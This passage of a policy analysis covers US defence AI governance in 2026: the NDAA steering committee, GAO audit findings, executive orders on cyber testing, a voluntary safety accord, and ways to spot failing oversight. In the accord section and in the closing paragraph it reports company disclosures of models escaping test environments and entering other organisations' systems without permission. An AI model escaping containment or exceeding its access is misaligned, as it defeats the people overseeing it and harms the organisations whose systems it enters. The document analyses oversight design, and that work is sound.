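- write a strategy for adopting and overseeing it, with measurable goals, the resources needed and ways for people to override it;
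- develop defences against adversaries' AI.

This is close to a full programme of strategic analysis, and its leaders are senior enough to act on the results. The deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-ranking official, co-chairs the committee with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military's second most senior officer. The deputy secretary must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee's legal authority ends on 31 December 2027.

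The law is much less demanding about how the committee works, requiring it to meet only once every three months. In *The NDAA*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out that it might meet just three or four times before the report is due. Four two-hour meetings would give each of the 13 officials whose posts the law lists about 37 minutes to speak on all six duties. Congress also gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues expect that busy members may send subordinates, who could write an acceptable report but leave the harder disagreements for later.

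It is unclear whether the committee exists. In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks asked for a briefing within 60 days on the department's plans. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that the department had formed the committee or that it had met. That is weak evidence of failure, because the law does not require the department to announce either. The report due in January will be a better test, particularly if it contains the measurable goals and identifies which budgets or plans should change.

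Congress has stronger tools than letters, such as limiting funds. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes another section of the same law, which limits money for a command-and-control programme until the department provides a framework for guiding investment and measuring progress. Section 1535 has no such condition, so no programme loses money if the committee never meets.

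### Speed and capacity at the Pentagon

The department's leaders are paying attention to AI. In January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI first" fighting force. In it he set new timelines, told the department to measure how new AI capabilities affect its missions, and called for models free of supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the strategy states that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (AI that does not quite do what people intend).

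That judgement may be right for software that sorts invoices but wrong for software that chooses targets. Another section of the 2026 defence act requires the department to weigh the security benefits against the harm of slowing AI down when it sets security rules for contractors. Officials who know that their secretary wants speed may find it hard to report that the benefits outweigh the harm of a delay.

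The best evidence on capacity comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the department tries to make its use of AI safe and trustworthy. Officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026. GAO found that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), whose office oversees this work, has problems with staffing and collaboration across the department.

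An organisation can evidently have an ambitious strategy from the top and still need an auditor's help with rather basic management. GAO recommended that the CDAO address its workforce needs and define roles, responsibilities and a meeting frequency for the forum in which officials discuss and resolve problems with responsible AI. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on similar AI issues.

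The CDAO has also lost rank. It reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department had it report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead. Four months later Congress made the deputy secretary co-chair of the Steering Committee. The co-chair is therefore one step further than before from the office that knows most about the department's AI. Moving the CDAO could still help if it brings the office closer to the engineers. GAO did not study the committee's work.

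Testing capacity may also run short. Section 1533 of the defence act gives a team led by the CDAO until 1 June 2027 to write a standard way to assess AI models, and the department until 1 January 2028 to assess its major systems. Suppose 60 of the 378 uses count as major and each assessment takes six weeks. Each group of assessors could finish five in the roughly 30 weeks between the deadlines, so the department would need 12 trained groups. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying rules so they can adopt the most advanced models quickly. That deadline fell eight months before the assessment method is due.

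The law counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and it leaves out systems used solely for research and testing. Basumallik and colleagues warn that this could exclude some of the most powerful systems. This gap is serious because a sudden military gain from AI could come from a team of far fewer than 500 codebreakers.

### The June order on cyber security

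On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cyber security, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Some of its instructions to federal agencies are easy to check. For example, the Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Other instructions are so vague that almost any action would satisfy them. The secretary of defense had 30 days to "prioritize" the defence of the department's computers by taking "appropriate and expeditious action".

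The order also gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". This process comes close to a signpost because it has a measurement, a threshold and a named official.

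But the action it triggers is weak. Developers may give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, but they don't have to, and the order rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence. A company in a hurry has the most reason to decline, and it might be the one the government most wants to examine. The threshold also depends on cyber skills alone, so a model that was outstanding at AI research but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme. Thirty days' warning is far too short for a government that needs two years to expand its computing power.

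Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about how much the order matters. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* sees little desire in the administration to regulate the industry. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm note, stresses the new institutions, since the administration had never dealt directly with testing frontier models before release. Each is right about part of the order. It gives the government very little new power over companies, but officials who run tests every few months will build up skills and records that a later government could use.

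The Commerce Department can get the same information separately. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let its Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

### The September order, the accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The order of 29 September 2026 mostly changes terminology. It tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026), the legal meaning stays the same, and existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old term. The one substantial task went to the president's science adviser, who had 60 days to draft a new definition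 for Congress. That could matter, because a definition decides which systems a law covers.

The government's new term, "super intelligence", makes planning harder because it covers spam filters as well as what analysts call *superintelligence*. Readers of a budget request for "super intelligence" will have to check whether the money would pay for office software or a crash programme.

On the same day Trump and leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks on frontier models:

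1. controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and in use;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently;
4. a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. The four layers are still a sensible design, and they respond to real incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models escaped a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. But the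 audit reports go to each company's board, so a government that wants to use them for planning would need a further agreement to see them.

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force that will coordinate federal work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) lists the other members announced that day: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff, so its proposals can reach a decision quickly.

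Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force had adopted a charter by mid-October. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force had told AI companies to report incidents. If the 120-day clock started in mid-October, it runs out in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the Steering Committee's report is due. Michael is also the under secretary for research and engineering, which gives him a seat on the Steering Committee and authority over the CDAO. He could make sure that the two bodies use the same forecasts, or he could become a bottleneck for both.

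Clayton also has to run the intelligence agencies, so the Force's work depends heavily on whether he has deputies who work only on AI. Trump asked the Force both to keep America in the lead and to protect the public, and these goals could conflict. If a test shows that a popular American model is dangerous, the same few people will have to decide whether to slow it down.

### China and smaller states

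China's leaders have put more emphasis on getting AI into use. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for its "AI Plus" initiative, which aim for the use of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A target with a number and a date gives ministries something to check, which neither the September order nor the accord provides.

A numerical target can also encourage the wrong work. A provincial official can reach a high figure by counting every phone with an AI assistant, whether or not anyone uses it. Observers reported unused data centres in 2025, which suggests that some local investment ran ahead of demand. A better measure would be finished work, such as correctly processed tax returns per employee. If Ding is right that countries gain most by spreading a technology widely, China has chosen the more important goal but perhaps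 a poor way to measure it.

Smaller states have a stronger reason to concentrate on adoption. A country with a $500 billion economy cannot hope to match the leading developers, because US private investment in AI in 2024 alone equalled a fifth of that amount. But it can download open-weight models that are only months behind the best. If better training and purchasing added 0.1 percentage points to its annual growth, its economy would be about $5 billion a year larger after ten years. By then, a programme costing $200 million a year would have paid for itself several times over.

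Singapore's 2023 national strategy, which plans to increase the number of AI practitioners to 15,000, fits this approach. Britain has also invested in testing. Its AI Security Institute evaluates foreign companies' models, which gives ministers their own evidence for much less than it would cost to build a frontier model.

Access is the weak point for these countries because a foreign supplier may raise its prices or withdraw a model, or its government may order it to. The June order lets American officials and companies choose which partners get early access, but it does not guarantee that allied governments will be included. A smaller state could therefore add its own signpost. If one foreign supplier handled more than half of the AI work in hospitals or tax offices, the ministry would have to sign a second supplier or keep an open-weight model ready on its own computers. The state could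 give the whole task to one senior official with a staff of five or ten.

### How failure shows

Leaders can look for four common failures without knowing much about AI.

| Failure | How it shows | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A committee makes no decisions | Minutes record briefings, but no budget, post or plan changes | A list of what the committee changed in the past year |
| Nobody scores the forecasts | Officials cannot say how last year's forecasts turned out | Past forecasts beside the results |
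| Planners treat one scenario as fact | Probabilities disappear as papers move up to ministers | What the plan would do if the scenario were wrong |
| Interested parties supply the evidence | Most figures come from companies that sell AI or departments that want money | The source of each figure that affects the decision |

Basumallik and colleagues note that the Pentagon has used committees to speed up work on software and autonomous systems, but that these committees sometimes exist mainly to show Congress that something is happening. Attendance is an early clue, because a committee has probably lost its authority if the deputy secretary chairs the first meeting and an assistant chairs the third.

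Scoring forecasts takes little effort. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a team gave ten events an 80 per cent chance each and six of them happened. Its average score is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.28. Someone who knew nothing and always answered 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. The team was overconfident, and a minister who saw the score could give less weight to its next 80 per cent forecast.

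Officials can come to treat a scenario as fact without deciding to. For example, an analyst might write in January that there is a 30 per cent chance of AGI by 2030. By March a summary says that AGI "could arrive by 2030", and in May a budget request describes what the ministry needs "when AGI arrives". The same can happen to a forecast of slow progress, when "probably gradual" becomes a plan with no provision for anything else. Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds offer a quick test, since a plan that makes sense in only one of them probably rests on a scenario that officials have come to treat as fact.

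Reliance on evidence from interested parties is the hardest problem to avoid, because AI companies know more about their models than anyone else. Under the plans for the Force, Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Such a body could write good technical standards quickly, but it would also have reasons to set them at a level its members already meet. The American critical-technology lists of the 1980s and early 1990s had a milder version of this problem.

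Incident reports need careful interpretation. The public learned about the models that escaped their test environments from the companies' own disclosures. If one company reports ten incidents next year and its competitor reports none, the first may have worse controls, or it may be looking harder for incidents. Punishing the company that reports more would encourage both to look less. Government inspectors could find out which explanation is right by counting the incidents in a random sample of each company's test records.
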